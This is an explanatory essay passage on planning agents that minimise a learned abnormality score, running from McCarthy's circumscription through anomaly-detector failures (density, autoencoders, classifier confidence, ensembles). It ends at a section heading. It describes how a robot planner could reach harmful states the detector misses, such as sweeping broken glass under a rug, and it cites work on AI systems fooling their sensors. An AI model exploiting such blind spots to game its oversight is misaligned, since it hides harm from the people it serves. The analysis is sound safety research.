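# How planning agents find abnormal states that a learned detector scores as normal

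## What it means to minimise abnormality

A planning agent is a computer system that predicts where its actions would lead and takes the sequence that it predicts will best meet its objective. Its designers write the objective to describe a task, such as clearing a kitchen table, and this leaves out almost everything else that people care about in the kitchen. One way to cover the rest without listing it is to add a general instruction to keep things normal. A neural network, called the detector, can learn what normal looks like from recordings of ordinary days. It then gives each situation an abnormality score, which rises as the situation becomes less like the recordings. The detector's most important mistake for a planning agent is a missed abnormality, which is an abnormal situation that gets a low score, because an agent that searches for low scores may steer into one.

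Minimising abnormality began in logic, as a rule about what to believe. Some of its problems were already visible there, before the neural version existed.

### Circumscription

John McCarthy wanted programs to reason from common sense, but he met what he called the qualification problem. His 1980 paper, *Circumscription*, gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and of a size to fit each other, and however many such conditions a programmer adds, somebody can always think of another. McCarthy proposed stating that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. He then added a rule, called circumscription, that lets the program jump to the conclusion that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If nothing in the facts implies a missing oar, the program concludes that the boat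 is usable. This reasoning is "non-monotonic", meaning that a new fact, such as a leak in the boat, can remove an earlier conclusion.

McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, a draft of the paper that McCarthy (1986) published under the same title, gathered exceptions of every sort under a single predicate, ab, for "abnormal". Every object is abnormal in some way, so he applied ab to aspects of an object and not to the object as a whole. A bird that cannot fly may still be perfectly ordinary in having feathers. His axioms about flight, cut down to the five he used for a worked example, are these:

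- ¬ab(aspect1(x)) → ¬flies(x). A thing does not fly unless it is abnormal in aspect 1.
- bird(x) → ab(aspect1(x)). Birds are abnormal in aspect 1.
- bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x)) → flies(x). A bird flies unless it is abnormal in aspect 2.
- ostrich(x) → ab(aspect2(x)). Ostriches are abnormal in aspect 2.
- ostrich(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect3(x)) → ¬flies(x). An ostrich does not fly unless it is abnormal in aspect 3.

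The axioms alone do not settle whether a given sparrow flies, because they leave open that it is abnormal in aspect 2. Circumscription closes the gap by requiring that as few things are abnormal as the axioms allow. Write Φ(ab, flies) for the five axioms joined together. The circumscribed theory is then

Φ(ab, flies) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀flies′ [ Φ(ab′, flies′) ∧ ∀z (ab′(z) → ab(z)) → ∀z (ab(z) ↔ ab′(z)) ].

Minimising abnormality means that the predicate ab satisfies the axioms and no other predicate ab′ that satisfies them marks a strictly smaller set of things as abnormal. If the birds and the ostriches are given in advance, the result matches common sense. The only abnormal things are aspect 1 of each bird and aspect 2 of each ostrich, and the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not ostriches. McCarthy checked the proof with an interactive theorem prover.

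In that formula, one set of abnormalities is "smaller" than another only if the other contains it, so the formula often cannot rank two solutions with different abnormalities. McCarthy ran into this problem with a canary called Tweety, which could be abnormal among things in general, by flying, or abnormal among canaries, by staying on the ground. One variant of the axioms did not decide between the two. His working note *Yet another approach to circumscription* (1987) replaces the predicate with a function, which he named the abnormality function. It assigns each model of the axioms (each way the world could be that satisfies them) a value in some ordered domain, and the reasoner chooses the models with the lowest value.

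For the birds he sketched a value made up of truth values for five oddities: having no feathers, being a canary but not a bird, being a bird that does not fly, being an ostrich that flies, and flying at all. Suppose the value lists them in that order. A feathered canary that flies then gets 00001, and one that stays on the ground gets 00100. If the ordering compares these values place by place, neither is lower than the other. The note credits a colleague, Vladimir (presumably the logician Vladimir Lifschitz), with observing that the truth values can be read as the digits of a binary number. The flying canary then scores 1 and the grounded one scores 4, so minimising the score leads to the conclusion that Tweety flies.

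It is a short step from the place-by-place ordering to a real-valued score, but the score also compares different abnormalities, which the ordering leaves unranked. Whoever builds the scoring function has to get all of those comparisons right.

### From what to believe to what to bring about

McCarthy's reasoner minimises abnormality to decide what to believe when the facts leave a question open. It concludes, for example, that nothing is wrong with the boat, and can withdraw that conclusion when a new fact contradicts it. McCarthy also imagined a program that uses such conclusions to make a plan, then either carries it out at once or looks for further facts first, but the goal of that plan was still to cross the river. An agent whose goal is low abnormality uses the same minimisation to decide what to bring about. It acts so that nothing will count as wrong with the boat, and mending the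 leak is only one way to do that.

Circumscription requires choosing which predicates the minimisation may vary and which stay fixed, much as a minimisation problem in calculus has variables and parameters. The choice can change the conclusions, as McCarthy found with his own axioms about birds. They work as intended when ab and flies are the variables. But he noted that if bird, ostrich, penguin and canary also vary, ab is false of everything and there are no birds. This happens because every bird is abnormal in some aspect, so abnormality is lowest when no birds exist. Another unwanted conclusion he listed is that no ostriches exist if nobody has mentioned one.

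Conclusions such as "there are no ostriches" are silly as beliefs but easy to correct. The existence of one ostrich, Joe, is enough to refute them, and McCarthy observed that adding axioms that name a particular canary and a particular ostrich restores the expected answers. But if "no ostriches" is a goal, an agent could achieve it by getting rid of Joe. The designer can't prevent this simply by declaring the ostriches fixed, as a logician would, because the agent's actions determine what can vary.

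Axioms can also look complete to the people who wrote them and still admit a solution nobody intended. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, describe a short story in McCarthy's style. A person is alive, someone loads a gun, everybody waits for a while, and then someone fires the gun at the person. One axiom holds that facts persist unless something is abnormal, and another that being shot with a loaded gun is abnormal with respect to staying alive. Minimising ab gives the intended solution, in which the person dies and the only abnormality is the end of their life when the gun is fired. It also gives a second solution, in which the gun stops being loaded during the wait and the person survives. This solution has only one abnormality too, and neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both are minimal. Hanks and McDermott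 found the same pair of solutions in two other non-monotonic logics, and concluded that the intended one depends on an ordering in time (abnormalities should come as late as possible) which none of these logics could express. An extra axiom that waiting never unloads a gun would repair this story, but circumscription was supposed to make it unnecessary to add such axioms one at a time.

When there are such ties, circumscription permits only the conclusions that hold in every minimal model, so the stray solution only weakens the verdict to "dead or alive". A planner, by contrast, accepts any single solution at the minimum, including one that its designers never thought of.

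### The planner's problem

Axioms for a whole kitchen would run into the qualification problem at once, and that is the attraction of learning the abnormality function from data. Suppose that a household robot has the job of clearing the table after dinner. A state, s, describes the kitchen at one moment: where the plates are, whether they are clean, where the people and the cat are. An action, a, is a command to the robot's motors lasting a second or so, and a plan is a sequence of T actions, a₀, …, a_{T−1}. The world model, f, is a network trained on the robot's past experience that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Starting from the current state, ŝ₀ = s₀, it predicts

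ŝ_{t+1} = f(ŝ_t, a_t),

where the hat marks a prediction. The detector turns a state into an abnormality score A(s). Detectors compute this number in several quite different ways, but for the planner it is only a number.

The planner is the algorithm that searches over plans. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives the textbook picture: a problem-solving system receives a cost function and a goal criterion and finds the least-cost sequence of actions that leads to a goal state. The robot's planner works in the same spirit with a second term in its cost. It chooses a₀, …, a_{T−1} to minimise

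J = Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} c(ŝ_t, a_t) + λ Σ_{t=1}^{T} A(ŝ_t).

Here c is the task cost, which might count seconds spent and plates still on the table, and λ ≥ 0 is how much task cost the planner will accept to avoid one unit of abnormality. When λ = 0, the robot ignores abnormality. When λ is very large, clearing the table has little effect on the plan, and the robot does whatever makes the predicted kitchen look most like the recordings, which may mean standing still.

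A designer can instead set a threshold τ and count a state as abnormal when A(s) > τ. The planner then minimises task cost alone, but rejects any plan that contains an abnormal state. McCarthy remarked that every object is abnormal in some way, and likewise no evening exactly repeats a recorded one, so τ has to allow some deviation. The threshold and the weighted sum can lead to different choices when a plan has a brief spike in abnormality. Suppose τ = 1 and two plans have equal task cost. The first has one state that scores 1.5 and scores zero elsewhere, while the second has twenty states that score 0.1 each. A planner using the threshold rejects the first plan, but one using the weighted sum chooses it because its scores total 1.5 rather than 2.

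Some invented numbers show what a missed abnormality does to the weighted sum.

| Plan | Task cost | Summed abnormality score | J at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the plates and put them away | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Sweep everything into the bin | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Put the dirty plates in the cupboard | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The planner's objective, which it minimises, is 10 + 2λ for washing up and 3 + 12λ for the bin, so washing up is the better plan at any λ above 0.7. The penalty doesn't rule out putting the dirty plates in the cupboard. Cupboards full of plates are more common in the recordings than robots washing up, so in this example the detector gives the cupboard plan an abnormality score of 1 and washing up a score of 2. The objective for the cupboard plan is 4 + λ, which is lower than 10 + 2λ at every λ, and raising λ widens the gap. If the cupboard plan had scored 3 instead of 1, washing up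 would be the better plan at any λ above 6. A larger penalty can therefore make up for a detector that slightly underrates how abnormal a plan is, but not for one that scores it as less abnormal than the plan people wanted. Whether the planner finds the cupboard plan depends on how hard it searches.

### Two senses of "normal"

When people ask a robot to keep things normal, they usually mean that it should do nothing they would object to, but the detector's score measures how common a state is in the training data. Minimising abnormality is appealing because common states are often ones people wouldn't object to.

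McCarthy had already noticed that "birds normally fly" can carry either kind of meaning. His list of uses for non-monotonic reasoning includes both rough statements of frequency, such as "most birds can fly", and conventions between people. As an example of a convention, he imagines a client who orders a bird cage and gets one without a top. The client can refuse to pay, even though he never said his bird could fly, because a client whose bird can't fly is expected to say so. That convention would still be correct, though inefficient, if most caged birds were flightless. A third use, which involves no probability, is to state a policy. McCarthy takes his example from Jon Doyle, in which the meeting will be on Wednesday unless someone explicitly decides otherwise.

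A detector trained on recordings of a household scores a state by how rarely states like it appear in them. A birthday cake with lit candles appears in the kitchen only once or twice a year, so it raises the score even though nobody objects to it. If the family leaves a pan on the stove every evening with its handle within a small child's reach, the score stays low. A better detector would not help, because the state really does resemble the training data. Designers can narrow the gap between what is abnormal and what is unwanted by recording only evenings they approve of, but the score still measures likeness to those evenings rather than approval.

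Strictly speaking, a missed abnormality is a state that differs from the ordinary ones but still gets a low score, such as a cupboard of greasy plates in a house where nobody has ever put plates away unwashed. The pan handle is not a missed abnormality because it doesn't differ from the ordinary states. Better detection can remove missed abnormalities, but it would not change the position of the pan handle.

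### Three routes to a missed abnormality

The planner computes A on a state predicted from sensor readings. An error in the readings, the prediction or A itself can give an abnormal outcome a low score.

The detector can score a state wrongly even when the robot has recorded it correctly. The robot's description of the cupboard includes the grease on the plates, but the score stays low because it depends mostly on where the plates stand.

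The world model can wrongly predict a normal state. Suppose the robot plans to stack thirty plates and the model predicts that the stack will stand. The detector correctly gives the predicted state a low abnormality score, but the real stack falls over.

The sensors can show a normal scene while the state is abnormal. For example, if the robot sweeps a broken glass under the rug, neither the camera image nor the state description the robot derives from it includes the glass.

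These failures look much alike in the planner's output, where each is a plan with a low J, but they differ once the robot acts. If a stack of plates falls, the next camera image shows the broken plates and the score jumps, so the robot can stop, though too late to save the plates. Greasy plates in the cupboard cause no jump, because the detector scores the real state as low as the predicted one. The glass under the rug stays hidden until somebody lifts the rug. Rechecking the score after each action therefore gives the robot some protection against errors in its world model, but hardly any against the other two failures.

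Hidden states are hard to rule out even in principle. In the research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a system that must put food in a room. A camera, a scale and a person with a button supply the evidence. The system could satisfy all three with a printed picture of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight and some trickery. More sensors make the deception harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this approach scales to very capable systems. They suggest instead that the system compare states by the future observations they lead to, because moving the camera would reveal that the sandwich is only a picture. But they note that this fails if the system replaces its inputs with those from a simulated room, since every future observation then matches as well. They describe a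 possible patch worth exploring, which is to use only features that change slowly, so that a state inside the simulation has to stay close to the state just before it, when the missing sandwich was still discoverable.

### Conservative concepts

The same agenda probably gives the closest statement of the general problem, which it calls "conservative concepts". The aim is to train a classifier whose concept excludes highly atypical examples and edge cases, so that a system can pursue the concept and get a sane result. The discussion starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

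Taylor and colleagues use screwdrivers as an example. A system learns from scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other things, and is then told to make a screwdriver. People would like a fairly average one. If the system has learned the simplest concept that separates the examples, an extremely tiny screwdriver may qualify and may take fewer resources to make. If it has learned the tightest concept, only the 10,000 originals qualify, and the system can make nothing because it cannot copy any of them as precisely as they were scanned. The concept they want lies somewhere between, but they admit that it is unclear what a reasonable one would be, or even whether conservative concepts are a natural kind.

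One method is to train a classifier and have the system build whatever the classifier accepts most confidently. This fails because the classifier learns from the negative examples in its training set, which include few of the edge cases that an optimiser will find. Abnormality scores have the same problem. Adding edge cases to the training set helps only in part, because people find strange objects hard to label, and the neural networks of the time still had adversarial examples (inputs that exploit a model's errors) after training on many correctly labelled ones. Another method has a generator try to produce objects that a critic cannot tell from real ones. The generator may never succeed, because telling objects apart may be much easier than making them. In the agenda's example, the system does not have the exact shades of paint on the original screwdrivers.

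Taylor and colleagues consider compressing each example to its important features, perhaps with an autoencoder (a network that squeezes its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it), and generating new objects that match the examples on those features alone. They warn that the autoencoder may have adversarial examples of its own, odd things that it treats as a match, but suggest that good anomaly detection might help. They recommend building such a system and probing its limits. The anomaly detector would then have to meet the requirement that they set for the screwdriver concept. In the notation of the robot's planner, A(s) would have to be high both on the abnormal states in an ordinary test set and on any abnormal states that a planner reaches by minimising A(s).

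## What learned detectors measure and where they miss abnormality

Researchers usually test a detector on normal and abnormal inputs that they chose without looking at its scores. This is easier than detecting the abnormal states that a planner finds, but each common kind of detector still misses some abnormal inputs, and the detector's formula often explains which ones.

Most results are given as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a higher abnormality score than a randomly chosen normal one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector reaches 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. Below 0.5, abnormal inputs usually score as more normal than the normal ones. Because the AUROC is an average, it can hide serious misses. If 1% of the abnormal inputs score below every normal input and the rest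 score above every one, the AUROC is still 0.99.

### Five kinds of score

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point where the probability density of normal data is at or below some threshold. Nobody knows that density for a kitchen, so a detector learns a substitute from examples. There are five common kinds of substitute, one of which, distance, has two standard versions.

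| Detector | Abnormality score A(x) | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Density model | −log p_θ(x) | Normal data, on which training raises p_θ |
| Autoencoder | ‖x − D(E(x))‖² | Normal data, on which training lowers this error |
| Distance (Mahalanobis) | (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ) | Mean and covariance of normal data |
| Distance (nearest neighbour) | minᵢ ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖ | A stored set of normal examples xᵢ |
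| Classifier confidence | 1 − max_k [exp f_k(x) / Σ_j exp f_j(x)] | Normal data with class labels |
| Ensemble disagreement | (1/M) Σ_m ‖g_m(x) − ḡ(x)‖² | Normal data with something to predict |

Here p_θ is a density with learned parameters θ. E is the half of an autoencoder that compresses the input, and D is the half that rebuilds it. The features φ(x) are usually the activations in a late layer of a network, and μ and Σ are their mean and covariance over the normal data. A classifier produces a number f_k(x) for each class k, and the softmax, the expression in square brackets, turns these numbers into confidences that add up to 1. In an ensemble, M networks g₁, …, g_M learn the same task from different random starting points, and ḡ is their average prediction.

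Ruff and colleagues also describe group anomalies, in which each point is normal by itself but the collection is abnormal. Every score in the table depends on one input at a time, so the robot could fill and empty the same kettle forty times in an evening without raising any of them.

### The densest point of a Gaussian

A density model can miss an abnormality even when it has learned the density exactly. Suppose that the robot's state consists of 1,000 independent measurements and that, over ordinary evenings, each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Write r for the distance of a state from the centre, where every measurement equals its mean. The abnormality score is then

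−log p(x) = 500 log 2π + r²/2.

The square of each measurement averages 1, so r² averages 1,000 and r is usually close to √1000, or 31.6. The standard deviation of r is only about 0.7, so nearly every evening lies in a thin shell with r between 29 and 34. Evenings' scores average about 1,419 nats (units of natural logarithm), with a standard deviation of about 22. The centre scores 919, so its log-density is 500 nats above the average and its density is about 10²¹⁷ times that of a typical evening.

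But the chance that an evening falls within a distance of 1 from the centre is less than 1 in 10¹²⁸⁴. Density is probability per unit of volume, and there is almost no volume near the centre. In 1,000 dimensions the volume of a ball grows as the thousandth power of its radius, so a ball of radius 1 has 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰ times the volume of a ball that reaches the shell. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) gives the general version of this example, in which the gap in log-density grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

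At the centre, all thousand measurements of an evening are exactly average. Real evenings are always a little unusual in many ways at once, so the lowest-scoring state almost never occurs. That state may be harmless if the measurements are room temperatures, but if they are pixels, it is a blurred average of all the pictures and looks like none of them.

### Likelihoods of unfamiliar images

Deep image models have a similar problem. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored new images in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464. Photographs of house numbers from another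 collection, SVHN, averaged 2.389, so the model assigned them a higher likelihood than new photographs of the kind it was trained on. With 3,072 pixel values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Images of a single flat colour scored even lower, at 0.589.

A PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder also ranked the collections in the same order. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not score CIFAR-10 images higher than house numbers.

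To explain it, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-density by a quadratic around the mean image. For a version of Glow that changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, the average log-density of SVHN minus that of CIFAR-10 comes out as roughly

(1/2σ²) (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²).

The three numbers are the amounts by which the pixel variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN, summed over each colour channel. The α's depend on the model's weights, and σ² is the variance of its internal Gaussian. Every term is a square times a positive number, so the result cannot be negative, whatever weights training produces. The two collections have nearly the same mean, but SVHN's images of house numbers vary less around it and so lie closer to the centre of the Gaussian. Reducing an image's contrast also moves it towards the centre, and in experiments, greying the images in either collection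 raised their likelihood. Similarly, a robot camera facing a blank wall could produce a lower abnormality score than one facing the kitchen.

### The typical set

One response is to treat a density that is too high as abnormal, just like one that is too low. Information theory defines the typical set of a distribution as all sequences of N samples for which

| −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) − H | ≤ ε,

where the entropy H is the average value of −log p(x) and ε is a small tolerance. When N is large, nearly all the probability falls in this set. A detector for single states uses N = 1 and takes the deviation itself as its score, |−log p(x) − H|.

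For the 1,000 measurements this is |r² − 1000|/2. The centre now scores 500, while ordinary evenings usually score below 45, so the test catches it. But the score still depends only on r. A state in which all the measurements equal 1 has r² = 1000 and scores 0, the lowest possible value, although no ordinary evening looks like that. Wang and colleagues constructed a family of outliers that includes this state. In each one, the first two coordinates lie on a circle of radius √2, and the remaining coordinates repeat them.

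Wang and colleagues proposed checking for such patterns directly. Their test uses a model of normal images to predict each pixel value from the ones before it, then subtracts the prediction. For a normal image, the remainders should be white noise, meaning that they do not correlate with one another. The abnormality score is the sum of their squared correlations at several spacings, so it is high for the repeating outlier. They compared this score with others on pairs of image collections, using deep models that predict pixels in sequence. In their AUROC results below, the first collection of each pair is the normal one. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and TinyImageNet is a varied set of small photographs.

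| Score | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | TinyImageNet vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-density | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Distance from the median log-density | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Density ratio | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| White noise | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The second row is a typicality test for single images. It corrects much of the failure on house numbers but does worse than plain density on faces, because it also penalises normal photographs with unusually high densities. In the last column it is barely better than chance. A simple Gaussian fitted to the pixels, with no neural network, had an AUROC of only 0.02 on house numbers using plain density. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that the failures come from a defect in deep models. Their white-noise test also worked well in most cases with that Gaussian, which suggests that the usual benchmarks can be solved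 from low-level pixel statistics and are weak tests of whether a detector responds to what a picture shows.

All this assumes a good estimate of the density. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, checked that assumption on artificial data drawn from a known mixture of 20 well-separated Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. They fitted a model of the same form five times, and each time it covered the data with only about 12 clusters, which put high density in the gaps between the real ones. Nearly all true samples fell in each model's typical set, so testing the model on fresh normal data would not have revealed the problem. But only about 40% of the samples drawn from a learned model were typical of the true distribution. Maximum likelihood training rewards high density at the data points and does not directly penalize it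 elsewhere, and Laine and Tomlin argue that a more flexible model is unlikely to fix this.

### How a change of coordinates reorders densities

Plain density and typicality both treat density as a fact about the kitchen. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that it also depends on how somebody chose to describe the kitchen. If an invertible function f converts one description x into another, f(x), then

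p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises it.

Suppose the robot records the time t that its arm takes to cross a table one metre wide. If the density is 0.5 at one second and 0.1 at four seconds, the slow crossing has the higher abnormality score. Another engineer records the average speed instead, v = 1/t. Converting from time to speed multiplies each density by t², which gives 0.5 for the fast crossing and 1.6 for the slow one. The fast crossing now has the higher score, although the arm's movements are the same.

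Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector's verdict should not change under any continuous, invertible change in how the data is described. They prove that density violates this principle. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is a description in which the density at every point equals that score. In another description, the density is the same everywhere, so it cannot separate abnormal states from normal ones, and the typicality test accepts them all. Even if the overall distribution is fixed in advance, in two or more dimensions a change of description can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point while leaving that distribution unchanged.

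One of their examples works in ordinary coordinates. They generated 15,625 pixels. Nearly all were close to black, about one in a thousand was white, and about one in ten thousand was a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels. But a density score flags only the dark grey ones, because the near-black pixels are spread over a thousand times more colour volume than the white ones, which gives both groups the same density.

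It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design inputs to mislead a density score, but they note that cameras and image processing determine how images are represented, and nobody chose that representation for detecting anomalies. The Glow experiments contain what looks like a real case. Glow converts an image into internal coordinates and computes the image's log-density by adding a term for the change in volume to the log-density in those coordinates. House numbers had slightly lower densities than CIFAR-10 photographs in the internal coordinates, as desired, but the volume term reversed the order. However, house numbers also had higher densities in the version of Glow with a constant volume term, so the choice of coordinates cannot be the whole explanation.

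A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because a change of description multiplies both by the same factor. The density-ratio row in the table above compares the image model with a general-purpose image compressor. Using this ratio raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.16 to 0.86, but on CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet the AUROC was 0.39, which is worse than chance. The second density is in effect a guess about what abnormal inputs look like, and the guess is wrong for some pairs of collections.

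### Reconstruction error and distance

Autoencoders can detect anomalies without estimating a probability density. They rely on the assumption that a network trained to reconstruct only normal inputs will reconstruct abnormal ones badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can instead reconstruct anomalies perfectly, even when they lie far from all normal data.

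A linear autoencoder can give zero error to a state far outside the normal range. If the normal states are (t, t) with t between 0 and 1, an autoencoder that compresses the two numbers to one learns to project each input onto the diagonal line through the data. The state (0.6, 0.4) is close to the normal states but off the line, so its squared error is 0.02. The state (1000, 1000) is on the line, so its error is 0. The autoencoder has learned that the two numbers are equal, but not how large they can be. Bouman and Heskes found the same kind of failure in non-linear autoencoders, on tabular data and real images. A robot whose two grippers normally press equally hard could therefore crush a glass without raising the error, as long as both pressed equally.

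Distance scores can miss abnormal states in the middle of the data, even though they rise as a state moves away from the data, at least in the features that the detector uses. In the Gaussian example, the Mahalanobis score is r², so the centre again gets the lowest score. Distance to the nearest training example also scores the centre as more normal than an ordinary evening. With a million training examples, the centre is only about 28 units from its nearest neighbour, while a new ordinary evening is roughly 40 units from its own.

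The other weakness is the choice of features. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a detector trained on cats, where a dog with the same fur colour and texture as one of the cats can be closer to it in pixels than cats of different breeds are to each other. Features that capture whiskers and pupils would separate the two animals, but they are hard to learn without labels. The detector can miss the greasy plates in the cupboard for the same reason, because they look much like clean ones.

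### Confidence far from the data

A classifier can serve as a detector with little extra work, because low confidence can indicate an unfamiliar input. But Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence can also be high on unfamiliar inputs. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. For almost any input x, some class k has a confidence at αx that approaches 1 as the scale factor α grows.

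The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) in each. A ray from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each class output changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the class with the highest rate and the others grows without limit. The softmax depends on the differences between the outputs, so its largest value tends to 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, a condition that is hard to violate by accident.

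Hein and colleagues tested this with random noise. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, they had to multiply a noise image by a median factor of 8.1 to reach 99.9% confidence. Pixels have a limited range, so the enlarged values are not valid pixels and the theorem does not strictly apply to images. But when they clipped the values back into range, the classifier's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images. Many quantities in a robot's state, such as speeds and forces, do not have such tight limits.

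A classifier need not behave this way. The same researchers proved that in radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distances to the training points, confidence becomes nearly equal across all classes far from the data. Different training can also reduce the problem in ReLU networks. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.83 on noise. When half of every training batch was noise, and the classifier was trained to give that noise equal confidence in all ten classes, confidence on noise fell to 0.10, the lowest possible. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.85 to 0.98. But it stayed at about 0.85 for CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other classes, and a deliberate search close to the noise images still found inputs with high confidence.

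### Agreement among networks

Networks that start from different random weights tend to agree where the training data constrain them and may disagree elsewhere. An abnormal input gets a low disagreement score when all the networks make the same mistake about it, so an ensemble's value depends on how independent its networks' errors are.

Laine and Tomlin's artificial data are a favourable case for combining models, because their five models had merged the clusters in different ways and most samples from one model lay outside the typical sets of the others. Treating a state as abnormal if any model scores it as abnormal therefore removes much of the region that each model wrongly accepts. Laine and Tomlin also prove that, for a suitably constructed ensemble, the region that all members accept lies inside the true typical set.

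Nalisnick and colleagues found that combining models did not help with images. They trained five Glow models from different starting weights and averaged their likelihoods, but house numbers still scored as more likely than CIFAR-10 photographs, by almost the same margin as with a single model. Averaging does not measure how much the models disagree, but the result suggests that all five shared the error. Their quadratic approximation would explain why, because the sign of the likelihood gap does not depend on the weights, which are what differ between the models.

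### What normal data alone can teach

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) and its extension, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), study when more data or a better algorithm can remove these gaps. Each problem they consider pairs a distribution of normal inputs with a distribution of abnormal ones, and the algorithm receives samples only of the normal inputs. Detection is learnable for a set of such problems if some algorithm, given enough samples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error, at a rate that holds for every problem in the set.

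No detection algorithm succeeds on every possible problem, because normal and abnormal inputs may overlap. Fang and colleagues show that even without overlap, detectors built from fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also prove that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, such as when abnormal images clearly differ from normal ones in subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect a single detector to work everywhere.

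*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the number of samples needed vary from problem to problem. Even so, OOD detection remains unlearnable in general when the normal and abnormal distributions don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Any finite set of normal examples fits infinitely many problems, and the space between the examples is normal in some of them and abnormal in others.

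A detector can reject every abnormal input, with false alarms that become rarer as the training data grow, if every abnormal input lies further than some known distance τ from every normal one. Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm does this by accepting an input only if it is not abnormal in any detection problem that fits the data. With a gap of τ, the algorithm accepts whatever lies within τ of a training example, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector with a threshold. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without a gap when the normal and abnormal distributions do not overlap and either the normal or the abnormal ones have sufficiently smooth densities.

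For the robot, this guarantee would cover every abnormal state rather than an average over some of them, as planning requires. But the gap must exist in the detector's coordinates. If a film of grease moves the state by less than the difference between two ordinary evenings, no value of τ can admit the second evening and exclude the grease.

### Which changes detectors now catch

*Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena et al., 2024) distinguishes between a semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class absent from training, and a covariate shift, where a familiar class changes in style or setting. Recent experiments suggest that detectors handle large semantic shifts well and small covariate shifts badly.

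*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares several detectors trained on CIFAR-10, all of which had a high AUROC on every kind of unfamiliar image tested. The detectors also mostly ranked these kinds in the same order, with butterflies and handwritten digits scoring as the most abnormal and flipped and slightly perturbed CIFAR-10 images scoring closest to normal.

Covariate shifts in the much larger ImageNet collection were harder to detect. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports tests of detectors that compute a score from a trained classifier without retraining it. They were close to random on small shifts. Most reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.76 on larger shifts, which means a randomly chosen abnormal image would still score lower than a randomly chosen normal one about a quarter of the time.

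A detector scores higher on other benchmarks if it ignores these changes. In the full-spectrum tests that *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses, images with covariate shifts count as normal, and only new classes count as abnormal. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a severe version in which all the normal images come from four altered forms of ImageNet. On this version, fourteen existing detectors had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.69. The paper's own method, which puts more weight on whether the parts of an image belong together than on its appearance, reached 0.80. Its false positive rate was still 56%, which by the usual convention means that a threshold that passes 95% of the normal images also passes 56% of the abnormal ones.

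The two kinds of benchmark would treat the greasy plates in opposite ways. A greasy plate looks different but is still a plate, so full-spectrum tests would reward a detector for ignoring the grease. A detector meant to flag the grease would have to catch a small covariate shift, and detectors scored close to random on such shifts in the 2026 tests.

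## Why stronger search selects the detector's errors

A planner picks plans by their scores, so it encounters the detector's errors at a different rate from the one measured on a benchmark. The planner's rate depends on how many plans it compares, how it searches for them and how the errors are distributed.

### The optimiser's curse

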